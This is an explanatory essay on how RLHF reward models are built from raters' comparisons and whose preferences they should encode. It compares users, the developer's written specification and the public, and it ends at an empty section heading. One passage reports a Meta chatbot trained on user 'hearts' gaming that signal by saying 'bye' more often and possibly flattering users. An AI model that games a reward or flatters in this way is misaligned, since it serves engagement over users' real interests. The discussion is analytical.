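# Whose preferences a reward model should encode, and how to collect feedback from varied raters

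## How raters' judgements become a reward model

A reward model is a program that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a single number scoring the answer's quality. Companies use reward models to train language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training changes the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. The reward model learns its scoring rule from the choices of raters, people who read pairs of answers and mark the better one. Engineers don't write the rule themselves. The whole technique is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

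Developers need something like it because a language model starts out only predicting text. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, illustrates this with an unfinished sentence, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a Meta model that has had only the first stage of training, continues with George W. Bush, then goes on to the governor of Florida, an internet gambling law and the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3 405B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI that has also gone through the later stages, names Bush, gives the dates of his two terms and stops. Some of that difference comes from showing the model examples of questions with answers. Lambert credits RLHF mainly with the rest, which includes style and preferences that people hold but find hard to write down as rules.

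### From comparisons to a score

The standard method comes from OpenAI's *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team hired 40 contractors, chosen by a screening test, and trained GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, in three steps. First, the contractors wrote good answers to prompts, and the team trained GPT-3 to imitate them, using about 13,000 prompts. The contractors then ranked the model's answers to some 33,000 prompts, and the team fitted a reward model to the rankings. Finally, the language model answered some 31,000 prompts with no raters involved, while a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusted it towards answers that the reward model scored highly.

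The contractors preferred the resulting model, InstructGPT, to GPT-3 even when InstructGPT had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3 had 175 billion. Ouyang and colleagues said they had trained it on the preferences of "a specific group of people (mostly our labelers and researchers)", rather than on human values in any broader sense. In a preliminary check, raters who had produced none of the training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate. The check did not show how the model would fare with wider groups, or on prompts where people disagree about the right behaviour.

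Developers ask for comparisons because people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. Typically, a rater holds a conversation with the model, gets two candidate replies and marks the better one. Some early projects offered an eight-point scale, from a strong preference for one reply to a strong preference for the other, but used only the direction of the preference to fit the reward model, so a slight preference counted as much as a strong one. If both replies are wrong, the rater picks the less wrong one. According to Lambert, professional workforces do most of this rating for the best-known models. The developer and a data vendor agree on long written instructions beforehand, and each judgement costs about a dollar or more.

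To get from choices to scores, most reward models rely on the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, and σ converts any number into a probability. Equal scores give a probability of one half. The prediction depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding 100 to both doesn't change it. A score is therefore meaningful only relative to another score for the same prompt.

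Suppose 100 raters compare answers A and B, and 70 choose A. The formula matches that split when σ(d) = 0.7, where d is the gap r(A) − r(B). Solving for d gives ln(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85. An even split would give a gap of 0, and a 90 to 10 split would give a gap of about 2.2. The gap is 0.85 whether the 30 raters who chose B made a mistake or have different preferences.

In practice nobody solves for the gap by hand. The reward model is itself a language model with a small extra layer that outputs a number, and training adjusts it to make the following penalty small, averaged over all comparisons:

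penalty = −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

For the 100 comparisons above, the average penalty is 0.693 if the two scores are equal, falls to 0.611 at a gap of 0.85, and rises to about 0.73 at a gap of 2. Training therefore settles near a gap of 0.85. Fitting a model is more useful than keeping a table of results because the model can also score answers no rater has seen, based on the features they share with answers that raters chose or rejected.

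Developers then use those scores to train the language model. A reward model is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained too hard to maximise its scores picks up its flaws. Developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the model they started with, and a number called β sets the penalty's strength. Lambert shows that the ideal trade-off between reward and penalty gives each answer its old probability times e^(r/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. With β at 1, the reward gap from the 70 to 30 split multiplies the odds of A over B by 7/3, the raters' own ratio. With β at 0.1, it multiplies them by about 4,800. The developer's choice of β therefore determines how strongly a moderate majority among raters shifts the finished system towards the answer they prefer.

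### Training with fewer raters, or none

Direct preference optimisation (DPO), introduced in 2023, removes the separate reward model. The derivation above goes from scores to the ideal model's probabilities, and DPO works back from those probabilities to the scores. Up to a term that is the same for every answer to a prompt, r equals β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. That term cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, which uses only differences between scores. A developer can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons, making chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward model, though an implicit one inside the language model, so the raters' choices play the same role as before.

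With AI feedback, a language model makes the comparisons in place of a person. It appeals to developers largely because of its price, which Lambert puts at less than a cent per judgement. The best-known version is Constitutional AI, from Anthropic, which makes Claude. People write a list of principles, some as simple as asking whether an answer encourages violence. A language model revises its own answers using these principles, and developers train on the revisions. A language model also picks which of two answers better fits a principle, and those picks replace human comparisons.

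Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, traces the judgements in Constitutional AI to two sources. The designers contribute their preferences through the principles they choose. The judging model learns what a word like "harmful" means from the huge body of human writing used in its initial training, and its understanding may reflect community standards, independent moral thinking or some mixture. Lambert's rule of thumb is that human comparisons are noisy but have little systematic bias, while AI comparisons are consistent but biased. For instance, researchers have found that language models tend to favour their own answers over those of other models. Switching to AI feedback therefore keeps people's judgement in the reward but makes it harder to tell whose judgement it is.

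A rubric is a list of criteria for one prompt, against which a judging model marks each answer. In one of Lambert's examples, a museum curator wants five obscure artefacts for an exhibition on ancient mysteries. The ten criteria include a requirement for exactly five distinct artefacts, which can be checked by counting, and one for "informative and engaging language that stimulates curiosity", which takes judgement. Often a language model drafts the rubric too, but under instructions that a person wrote. One such set of instructions, for science questions, lets a criterion count for 1 to 5 points and takes off a point or two for common mistakes. People chose that scale and decided that brevity could earn points.

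Mathematics is the clearest exception. Gehrmann (2025) points out in *Reward Models Are Metrics in a Trench Coat* that when a problem has a known solution, the training signal needs little more than a check that the final answer matches the known one, and reward models matter much less. People still choose the problems, but they do not have to agree on what a good answer is.

### What can be checked and what cannot

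How widely that exception applies depends on which quality raters are judging. Coyne sorts the questions developers ask raters by the kind of standard that could settle them. A single request from a user can illustrate the main kinds: "I'm hungover. How much ibuprofen can I take today? Make it a joke I can post in the family group chat."

Whether the dose is correct doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. The leaflet in the packet gives the correct dose, and the number of tablets follows by arithmetic. A rater who has neither the leaflet nor the training can still mark the wrong answer as better, but that is a factual mistake.

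Whether a joke about drinking is offensive depends on the family. Some families would share it, but it might cause a quarrel in a household that avoids alcohol. A person can find out whether it is offensive by asking the people concerned. But the standard is what a community accepts, so the correct answer for one community can be wrong for another.

The reply could also vary in tone, from exclamation marks and a row of emojis to one dry line. A survey could show which version more people like, but not that everyone else is mistaken. According to Coyne, neither an excited nor a neutral tone is objectively correct.

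These kinds overlap. Coyne counts whether a tone is culturally appropriate as a matter of community standards, which seems right for, say, a letter of condolence. Some questions also combine a fact with a dispute. For example, the winner of the 2020 US presidential election is a fact, but people disagree about whether a chatbot should state it or decline to discuss the subject, and looking up the result does not settle that disagreement. Even "helpful", one of the most common words in instructions to raters, covers separate qualities such as correctness, coherence and length.

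An ordinary comparison doesn't separate these judgements. A rater comparing two replies to the hangover message may choose one for its ibuprofen dose, its joke or its emojis, but the reward model receives only the choice. Its score can therefore combine a preference about emojis with a fact about ibuprofen.

### What a rater is there to do

The kind of quality being judged affects what a rater can contribute, and Coyne distinguishes three roles. In the extension role, raters answer as the developer would in cases the developer has no time to decide, and the developer can overrule a rater it disagrees with. In the evidence role, raters tell the developer something it does not know, about the facts or about what a community believes, and the developer would be unreasonable to ignore it. In the authority role, raters decide on the public's behalf, and their decision gives the developer a reason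 to act even if it thinks they chose badly.

For the hangover message, a rater in the extension role would consult the company's policy on jokes about alcohol. A pharmacist who checked the dose would be supplying evidence, as would a rater who reported what families like this one find funny. A panel of citizens deciding whether chatbots should joke about drinking at all would be closer to authority. Coyne thinks only a group can have authority, and only if it is a random or representative sample of the population and the developer has agreed to be bound by its decisions. He places InstructGPT under extension because its makers wrote that they were aligning the model to their own preferences as researchers.

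These roles leave open whose judgements a reward model ought to encode, and there are four main answers. The first is the people who will use the system. Gehrmann argues that a reward model's data should reflect the preferences of the finished model's intended audience, and that developers need feedback from varied sources because so much of the quality of text has no objective measure. The second is the developer, who writes down how the model should behave and has human or artificial raters apply the document. The third is a representative cross-section of the population, including people who don't use the chatbot but are affected by what it writes. The fourth is each user individually, which means fitting a separate reward to each one instead of using a common score. The choice could well change the jokes a model writes, though it should not change the dose of ibuprofen it recommends.

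## The case for the system's own users

A company that sells a chatbot wants people to find its answers good, so it seems natural to ask the people who will read them. Gehrmann's argument, outlined earlier, starts from the more general premise that developers must collect data in a way that suits the model's purpose. He holds that a reward model's purpose is to reflect its audience's preferences. Because many of those preferences concern qualities with no objective measure, he argues that developers need feedback from diverse sources.

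Few people would dispute the opening premise, but Gehrmann states the purpose of a reward model without arguing for it. A company could decide that its reward model is meant to enforce a written policy, and under the same premise it should hire people who know the policy. Elsewhere in the paper, Gehrmann himself writes that judgements about when a model should refuse a request, or what counts as toxic, depend on the application and the policies that govern it, which gives the developer a say alongside the audience.

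The conclusion also requires, as well as a lack of objective measures, that people in the audience differ in ways a developer can track when it recruits. If they all liked the same jokes, raters from a single office would be enough. To support the claim that people differ, Gehrmann cites studies in which raters' culture and experience drastically changed their judgements. Even then, his premises support a rater pool that resembles the audience, which isn't always a diverse one. For a tool that drafts reports for French radiologists, adding raters from thirty countries would make the pool more diverse but less useful. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), a survey Gehrmann cites for this step, says it is unclear how best to select and train the people who give feedback.

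Gehrmann also asks for expertise. He writes that existing reward models already outperform non-expert raters in many cases, so only the best judgements can improve them further. This is in tension with the appeal to the audience, since most people who ask a chatbot about ibuprofen are not pharmacists. Developers can meet both demands by assigning raters according to the quality being judged, with pharmacists judging the dose and people like the user's family judging the joke.

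There is a good defence of the premise that Gehrmann leaves undefended. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, call users the best experts on answers to their own prompts. Someone who asks for a wedding toast knows the couple, the guests and how long she can speak before people get restless, so her choice between two drafts is evidence, in Coyne's terms. A contractor reading the same drafts has to guess at these things.

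### The gap between raters and users

The usual way of collecting comparisons loses much of that knowledge. Lambert and Calandra wrote in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023) that developers fit reward models to preferences over "a closed distribution, which does not match the end users". A limited group of people judges a limited set of prompts and answers, and different people then use the finished system for different requests. Lambert and Calandra made the remark in passing, in a paper about why a rising reward score need not mean a better model, and did not measure the gap. Developers have since made the same complaint, including Han, Chen and colleagues in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper from Meta. They wrote that the assumption that raters represent users fails when a system serves people on a massive scale.

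Researchers have measured differences in prompts more than differences in people. In *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance*, Seegmiller and Preum (2026) used WildChat, a collection of conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they typed. They grouped users by when they joined and how many prompts they sent a day. They then trained one copy of a small language model on a target group's prompts and another on a different group's, both with the answers OpenAI's models had given. Both copies answered new prompts from the target group, and GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, picked the better answers. The copy trained on the other group lost 88% of these comparisons. The average loss rate was 73% across all 192 settings, which also covered changes over time and between places.

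Those are large effects for groups defined only by how early and how heavily people used a service, but the experiment involved no reward models or human judges. *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) comes closer, reporting that reward models do worse on preference datasets other than the ones they were trained on. Because those datasets differ in their prompts, answer styles and rating rules as well as their raters, nobody can tell how much of the decline comes from the raters. Outsiders can't settle the matter with commercial data either. Lambert notes that, as of 2026, no open model comes with fully open human preference data, and he still lists as an open question whether preferences collected from professionals transfer to users. The mismatch in prompts is therefore well supported, but there is less evidence that hired raters want different things from users.

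### Estimating what future users would prefer

Padmakumar, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Binary*, put the users' view into a form that researchers can test. For each pair of answers, their target is the fraction of future users who would prefer the first:

p* = (number of users who prefer A) / (number of users)

If 700,000 of a million users would choose answer A, then p*, the share who prefer A, is 0.7. An ordinary dataset usually records one rater's choice, which gives a value of 1 or 0. Nobody can observe p* because the users have yet to arrive, so the team estimated it. They drew 25 pairs of answers from each of six datasets, 150 in all, and asked three raters how many people out of 10 would prefer answer A and how many would prefer answer B. They used the average of the three replies as their estimate. A rater who liked A could still reply that only two people in ten would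 agree.

The team compared these estimates with the predictions of a popular open reward model. The table gives the correlations, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means none. The last column shows the results after the team changed the training method.

| Pairs tested | Number | Original reward model | Changed reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| One correct answer | 44 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Several acceptable answers | 106 | 0.57 | 0.63 |
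| From datasets used in training | 100 | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| From other datasets | 50 | 0.38 | 0.49 |

The original reward model did much worse where several answers were acceptable, which is where the audience's preferences matter most. Some of that difference may come from the choice of pairs, since pairs with one correct answer came more often from datasets the reward model had trained on. Among pairs from those datasets alone, the correlation was 0.84 for pairs with one correct answer and 0.69 for pairs with several acceptable answers, a smaller gap than among all pairs.

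To improve the predictions, the team had Llama 3 70B, a Meta language model, judge each training pair ten times. They turned the split into a margin, m, which is 0 for five against five, 0.8 for nine against one and 1 when all ten agree. The training penalty becomes −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected) − m), which pushes the two scores further apart when the judgements agree. The correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.66 on PRISM, a dataset of conversations scored by raters from many countries, but fell slightly on two of the four training datasets.

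The test was small, with three raters and 150 pairs, and the team did not check the estimates against real users' choices. The question also does not specify which ten people the rater should imagine. One rater may picture colleagues and another the general public, and a developer who wants to serve a particular audience needs to know whom each rater had in mind.

### Who counts as the audience

A hospital that buys a tool for its radiologists can easily list the users and ask a good sample of them. The makers of a general assistant have no such list, and their users keep changing. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) reports that about 10% of the world's adults had adopted ChatGPT by July 2025, and that practical guidance, information and writing account for nearly 80% of conversations. The earliest users were disproportionately male, but the paper found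 that the gap between men and women later narrowed dramatically and that use grew faster in lower-income countries. A rater pool matched to ChatGPT's first users would have been out of date within three years. People who dislike a system's answers also tend to stop using it, so a developer that asks only current users may never learn why the others left.

Even a complete list of users would omit many people who read what the system writes. Someone who asks for a cover letter is the user, but a recruiter reads the result. The user's judgement still has some value, because she wants a letter that works and will choose the draft she expects the recruiter to like, but she may be wrong about what recruiters like. For writing that users pass on to others, a developer therefore has reason to recruit some raters who resemble those readers and, in the case of a cover letter, to ask them whether they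 would interview the applicant.

The system also affects people who neither use it nor read its answers. If a landlord asks for ways to avoid returning a deposit, the tenant may never see the reply. Counting the tenant as part of the audience would make the audience roughly everybody, and the users' view would no longer be distinct from the case for a representative public. It is more coherent to limit the audience to users and readers, and to ask separately what the system owes to everyone else.

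### How much each user counts

Padmakumar and colleagues count every user once. A developer might instead count every conversation, and the two methods can give opposite answers. Suppose 90 of a chatbot's 100 users have one conversation each and want short answers, while the other ten have 20 conversations each and want long ones. Short answers win with 90% if the developer counts users, but long answers win with 69% if it counts conversations, because the heavy users account for 200 of the 290. A developer who draws comparisons at random from its logs is counting by conversation, perhaps without noticing.

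Real logs can be more lopsided than this. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) reports that nearly 95% of WildChat's users had only one conversation. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) studied more than 500,000 English conversations from WildChat and found that more than a third involved generating fiction. Power users dominated these fiction conversations, and some repeatedly asked for versions of the same story, sometimes for months. Fiction therefore makes up a larger share of the data than it would if each user counted once.

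Counting each person equally protects occasional users, some of whom may use the system rarely because it serves them badly. Counting conversations gives more weight to the people the answers affect most, since a nurse who consults a tool twenty times a week has more at stake than a visitor who tried it once. A developer could compromise by capping the number of conversations it takes from any one person. Gehrmann's argument is compatible with all three methods, because "the preferences of the intended audience" could describe any of them.

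Feedback buttons also give more weight to users who are more willing to click. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to predict which replies from Meta's chatbot would get a heart, a reaction that users gave to about 0.1% of messages. They then trained versions of the chatbot partly on the reward model's scores and tested them on live users. A small weight on those scores raised the rate of hearts by 9.7%. A larger weight raised it by 28%, but the score from a separate reward model, trained on expert raters' judgments of helpfulness, fell by 16%. The chatbot also said "bye" about four times as often, because people tend to leave a heart as they sign off.

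These results support the complaint about hired raters, because users' reactions differed from the raters' idea of helpfulness. They are weaker evidence that the reactions can be trusted. The biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where users had already left the most hearts. Heavy use can add to this imbalance. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports that a small number of ChatGPT users account for a disproportionate share of emotional conversations. A developer that trains on hearts therefore gives extra weight to people who come for company and almost none to someone who checks a tax rule and leaves. A heart may also mean that an answer flattered the user rather than served her.

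Asking users to compare two answers, as ChatGPT sometimes does, gets round part of this problem, but nobody pays them to read carefully. Cai and Li propose showing each user one answer from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, then keeping the choices of users who favour the stronger model often enough. Their method estimates a user's attentiveness, η, from the formula

P(user picks the stronger model's answer) = 1/2 + η(p − 1/2)

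where p is the share of the whole population that would pick it. With p at 0.7, an attentive user (η = 1) picks the stronger model 70% of the time, and one who clicks at random (η = 0) picks it half the time. The simplest version assumes that all users would favour the stronger model equally often if they paid attention. A careful user with unusual taste can then look exactly like a careless one, and the filter would remove her. Cai and Li suggest grouping users to relax the assumption.

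Developers can also look for users' complaints and corrections in ordinary conversations. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, found that training on the content of such remarks helped with short test questions but not with longer and more complex ones. Even if users are the right people to ask, their remarks in conversation are not necessarily good training data.

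### An audience of a billion, and everyone outside it

Critics of a shared reward model doubt that such a large audience has a common preference to encode. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) compares using a shared model to making shoes in a single size, and calls the result "preference mediocrity", a reward that is wrong for nearly everyone. The paper proposes learning each person's preferences separately.

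A defender of the users' view can reply that a reward model only compares answers to the same prompt, so it doesn't need to know what a billion people want in general. For a question about Portuguese pensions, the relevant users are those who ask about Portuguese pensions, and they probably agree on a good deal, such as the correct retirement age. Developers can also separate what users share from what they don't. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) gives the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan, a correction that shouldn't apply to everyone who wants pasta. The study used a language model to decide whether each piece of feedback should apply to all future users who ask the same question, so that purely personal wishes could be left out.

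This reply answers much of the objection. It fails when people send the same words but want different things, as the users who wanted short and long answers might. A developer can still estimate that, say, 60% would prefer the short version, which is a fact about the audience even if the audience has no common preference. But the developer must still decide whether to satisfy the 60% every time, vary the answers, ask the user or fit a separate reward to each person.

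The case for users is harder to make when the system's advice affects someone else, such as a landlord's tenant. *Aligned with Whom?* (2022) distinguishes direct alignment, in which a system pursues its operator's goals regardless of harm to others, from social alignment, which takes into account everyone the system affects. Encoding only users' preferences in a reward model aims for direct alignment. Landlords who rate the advice on keeping deposits may well score it highly, even if it harms their tenants.

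Defenders could reply that users' preferences should govern only the choice among answers that do no serious harm to others, with that limit set by other means. Han and colleagues did something like this at Meta. They noticed that the reward model trained on hearts sometimes penalised justified refusals, because users seldom reward a chatbot for turning them down. To counteract this, they kept a separate safety score in training. That score came from expert raters marking violations, and users had no say in it. Limiting the role of users' preferences is a better reply than pointing out that users are often affected people too. A landlord may also be somebody's tenant, but he isn't thinking as a tenant when he rates advice on keeping a deposit, and in mid-2025 about nine adults in ten had not adopted ChatGPT at all.

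## The case for the developer's written judgement

If users' preferences should govern only within limits, somebody has to set the limits, and the developer is the obvious candidate. The developer's view is that the company's written standards should also govern the model's behaviour in general, and that raters should extend them to particular cases. On this view, a rater who disagrees with those standards about emojis or elections should follow them anyway, much as a newspaper's copy editor follows a house style she dislikes.

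### What OpenAI and Anthropic asked of raters in 2022

InstructGPT is the clearest early example. Ouyang and colleagues said they were aligning the model to their own preferences, and by proxy to OpenAI's, because they wrote the raters' instructions and answered questions about hard cases in a shared chat room.

The researchers also chose raters partly for agreeing with them. Candidates flagged passages likely to provoke strong negative feelings and ranked several answers to the same prompt. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement with their own judgements on each task. Candidates then wrote replies to delicate prompts, which the researchers marked out of 7, with 6 as a loose threshold. Candidates also named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise sensitive speech. The 40 or so people selected were mostly English speakers in the United States or Southeast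 Asia, and three quarters of the 19 who answered a survey were under 35.

The instructions shaped the results in ways largely unrelated to the raters' own tastes. OpenAI told raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but to do the reverse in the final tests. It also asked them to reward answers that admitted uncertainty, which the researchers suspect is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When someone asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

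Anthropic took the opposite approach in the same year. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) did not define "helpful" or "harmless" for their raters. They wrote, in a passage Coyne quotes, that "we simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". The researchers chose raters for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model, did not test whether the raters agreed with them, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that varied data and the wisdom of the crowd would work about as well as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

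The company still split the task into separate sessions for helpfulness and harmlessness, and raters tried to provoke bad replies in the harmlessness sessions, as *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes. Bai and colleagues also discussed hard cases with raters on Slack, which Coyne thinks diluted the independent judgement they were paying for. Their choice to leave "harmless" vague wasn't much of an endorsement of raters' values, either. They said they aimed to test training techniques, and a team with that aim can accept a vague definition more comfortably than a company that has to answer for a product.

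### Written specifications in 2025 and 2026

Both companies now publish long documents about how their models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (2025) says the Model Spec defines "how we want our AI models to behave". The company revised it partly in response to outside feedback. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior" and says OpenAI wants AI that more people can understand and help shape. People outside the company can contribute, but the document sets out how OpenAI wants its models to behave.

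Anthropic is more direct about whose values are involved. Its January 2026 announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, presents the constitution as "Anthropic's vision for Claude's values and behavior". Askell and Carlsmith wrote much of *Claude's constitution*, and its acknowledgements credit many people at Anthropic and elsewhere, along with several Claude models. Anthropic adds in the same text that some of its models for specialised uses don't fully fit the constitution.

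Anthropic also uses the constitution directly in training. It calls the document a crucial part of the process, but admits that Claude's answers may not always live up to it. Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, reports that the company uses it to produce synthetic training data and to rank responses. A language model can do that ranking in a rater's place, which is convenient because the document is so long. Willison (2026), in a blog post also called *Claude's new constitution*, puts it at over 35,000 tokens, the word fragments that language models process. A person would need well over an hour to read that much, and could hardly reread it for each comparison.

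Anthropic's new constitution for Claude relies less on fixed rules than the 2023 version. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic releases new AI 'constitution' for Claude* (2026), one reason for the change was that Claude struggled to apply the old guidelines to new situations. Anthropic now explains the reasons for its guidance and keeps a few absolute prohibitions, such as one on helping with biological weapons. This approach probably helps with unforeseen cases, but it also leaves more to the judgement of the person or model applying the document.

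### The argument from consistency

The most practical argument for the developer's standard is that it gives all raters the same one. OpenAI paid for only one rater on most InstructGPT comparisons. If each rater had followed her own idea of a good answer, the reward for a given prompt would have depended on who was working that day. With a shared standard, a developer can treat disagreement as noise and let the majority overrule a stray judgement, as Coyne notes. If the developer publishes the standard, outsiders can also compare the model's behaviour with what the company promised.

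InstructGPT's raters were only moderately consistent, however. Ouyang and colleagues found that they agreed with each other on 72.6% of comparisons. Suppose every pair has one answer that the developer would prefer, and each rater independently picks it with probability a. Two raters agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

a² + (1 − a)² = 0.726

which gives a value for a of about 0.84. Even if OpenAI had a definite view about every pair, then, its raters would have missed it about one time in six.

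It isn't clear that OpenAI had a single shared view. In an earlier project on summarising text, researchers agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. The tasks were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that "the developer's judgement" may itself be an average over people who disagree. Screening also didn't make raters noticeably more alike. A second group from the same vendors, who had not taken the screening test, agreed with each other 77.3% of the time. The test measured agreement with researchers rather than with other raters, so it may still have done what OpenAI wanted.

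A detailed written specification ought to improve on this, and the question is by how much. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, tried to measure the discretion that written principles leave to raters. They took 21 principles, including being helpful, avoiding racism and protecting free speech. They then had GPT-4o judge, for thousands of pairs of answers, which answer better followed each principle, if either did. Each pair fell into one of three groups:

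- **Consensus:** at least one principle favours an answer, and none favours the other.
- **Conflict:** some principles favour one answer and some favour the other.
- **Indifference:** no principle favours either answer.

Only consensus settles the choice between conflicting principles. The paper gives the example of a user who feels tired, can't concentrate and asks why. One reply lists depression, diabetes and a brain tumour as possibilities, another refers her to a doctor, and a third tells her to relax and get some sleep. Accuracy, referral to experts and reassurance are all reasonable principles, and a rater has to rank them to choose a reply.

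Principles conflicted in 15 to 20% of pairs. For the consensus pairs, Buyl and colleagues counted how often a rater chose the answer that the principles opposed, which they call arbitrariness. They used the conflicts to work out how each rater ranked the principles, with a formula of the same form as Bradley–Terry that compares the weights of two principles, instead of the scores of two answers, to predict which principle the rater will side with. The table gives the main results for two public datasets: the harmlessness comparisons that Bai and colleagues collected, and PKU-SafeRLHF, whose raters worked with 19 defined categories of harm. The last two columns show the percentage of principle pairs that a judge ordered differently from the human raters.

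| Judge | Arbitrariness, Anthropic data | Arbitrariness, PKU data | Different order, Anthropic data | Different order, PKU data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human raters | 28.9% | 14.4% | – | – |
| Reward models trained on their choices | 22–23% | 13–14% | 14–21% | 16% |
| Small language models trained with those reward models | 9–67% | 50–60% | 44–71% | 48–52% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 9.3% | 6.9% | 36.6% | 22.2% |
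| DeepSeek-V3 | 15.6% | 7.7% | 52.8% | 16.1% |

The 28.9% figure isn't enough to support Buyl and colleagues' conclusion that raters have excessive discretion and often use it arbitrarily. Anthropic had told those raters to use their own idea of harmlessness, and they never saw the 21 principles, which the researchers borrowed from another project. A pair also counts as consensus if one principle favours an answer and the other 20 favour neither. GPT-4o's reading of a principle isn't the only sensible one, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 departed from it too. The lower figure for the PKU raters, who had more definite categories to apply, mildly supports the case for the developer's written judgement, but the datasets differ in other ways, so the categories may not be the cause.

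Buyl and colleagues found that the reward models learned the raters' priorities fairly well, but the language models trained with those reward models did not. On the Anthropic data, training brought the language models' priorities no closer to the raters'. The researchers tested only two small models this way, and asked them to choose between answers rather than studying what the models wrote. Still, a developer who wants a document to govern a model's behaviour has to check the finished model as well as the raters.

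Adding principles wouldn't remove the discretion even if these numbers were different. More principles would cover more pairs but create more opportunities for conflict. Making the principles narrower would reduce conflict but leave more pairs uncovered.

Raters who have the same document can also interpret it differently. Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, tried to infer each rater's unstated policy from her decisions alone. They listed 483 concepts relevant to safety, such as ammunition, and used software to mark which ones appeared in each text. They then fitted a simple model to each rater's labels, in which a text is safe unless certain concepts, alone or in combination, count against it. This lets a researcher see what a rater objects to and compare her with others. When the raters were language models, the fitted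 models predicted their labels with over 80% accuracy. Accurate predictions don't prove that a rater reasons this way, but they can show a developer where to look for differences in interpretation.

The paper separates three reasons why raters' judgements differ from a policy or from each other. Raters may have misunderstood the task, for example by judging the user's message when the instructions asked about the reply. The policy may be ambiguous, as when it bans "offensive language" without mentioning quotation for teaching. Or the raters may hold different values. Better training deals with the first problem and clearer wording with the second, but Oesterling and colleagues point out that clearer wording often requires a choice between values. Under one published principle, models should encourage "freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood", and nobody can make that precise without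 deciding whose understanding of freedom to use. Supporters of the developer's view can accept this, since they think such decisions belong to the developer, but raters make those decisions until the developer does.

### Ownership and speech

Consistency alone doesn't justify choosing the developer's standard, since a citizens' panel could write a consistent document too. Coyne offers a reason to choose the developer under the heading of property rights. A company has a reputation at stake in what its model writes, and perhaps an interest in free speech. He thinks these interests favour the developer's judgement somewhat strongly on style and helpfulness, and slightly elsewhere. On tone, he sees no moral need to consult anyone else. Raters may know more than the company about what customers like, and the company may want to ask them, but it wrongs nobody by preferring a dry tone.

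That seems right about tone, but it shows only that a company may choose its chatbot's tone, even a tedious one. The company's claim that the chatbot's replies are its own speech also varies with the use. If someone asks which party has the better housing policy, readers may reasonably take the reply as reflecting on the company. If someone asks for help with a cover letter, the letter is theirs, and it is hard to see what interest the company has in how it sounds. Many people also use these models inside other firms' products. Ouyang and colleagues gave the example of a customer who wants the model to keep people on a platform for as long as possible, which may not be what those people want. Here the developer, its customer and the user can each claim the answer as partly theirs.

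A developer's claim to decide because it owns the model is weakest when other people bear the consequences. Just as owning a flat doesn't settle how a landlord may treat a tenant's deposit, owning a model doesn't settle what advice it should give that landlord. Similarly, Coyne would leave style largely to the developer, but he wants evidence from raters on medical doses and community standards. For political controversies, such as the question about the 2020 US election, he recommends seeking binding input from the public.

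### Keeping responsibility with one party

Coyne's other argument for the developer is about blame. If raters only apply the company's decisions, the company is responsible for all of them. If they supply independent evidence, the company can say it had good reason to trust their expertise. If they decide on the public's behalf, it can say it had no right to overrule them. Either excuse might be fair in a particular case, but if it leaves nobody responsible for the harm, the result is what philosophers call a responsibility gap.

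This argument has force for a system that millions of people consult, but it doesn't require raters to defer to the company. A car manufacturer that buys brakes from a specialist is still responsible for a crash, and a legislature could apply the same rule to AI companies, regardless of who rated the answers. A developer could hire pharmacists to judge doses, accept their verdicts and remain fully liable for the results. The developer's approach does rule out in advance the excuse that the raters were to blame, which is useful where the law is unsettled.

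A written judgement removes the excuse only if people outside the company can find out what the developer decided. They can learn at least part of this from a published specification, but not from a pile of comparisons. The online discussion *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* includes the objection that a full specification offers little reassurance unless the company commits to keeping it public, because next year's real version could be secret. The same objection applies to models used only internally, since a company could publish admirable principles for its chatbot while a more powerful model, working on the company's own research or lobbying, followed different ones.

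### Paternalism, narrowness and borrowed authority

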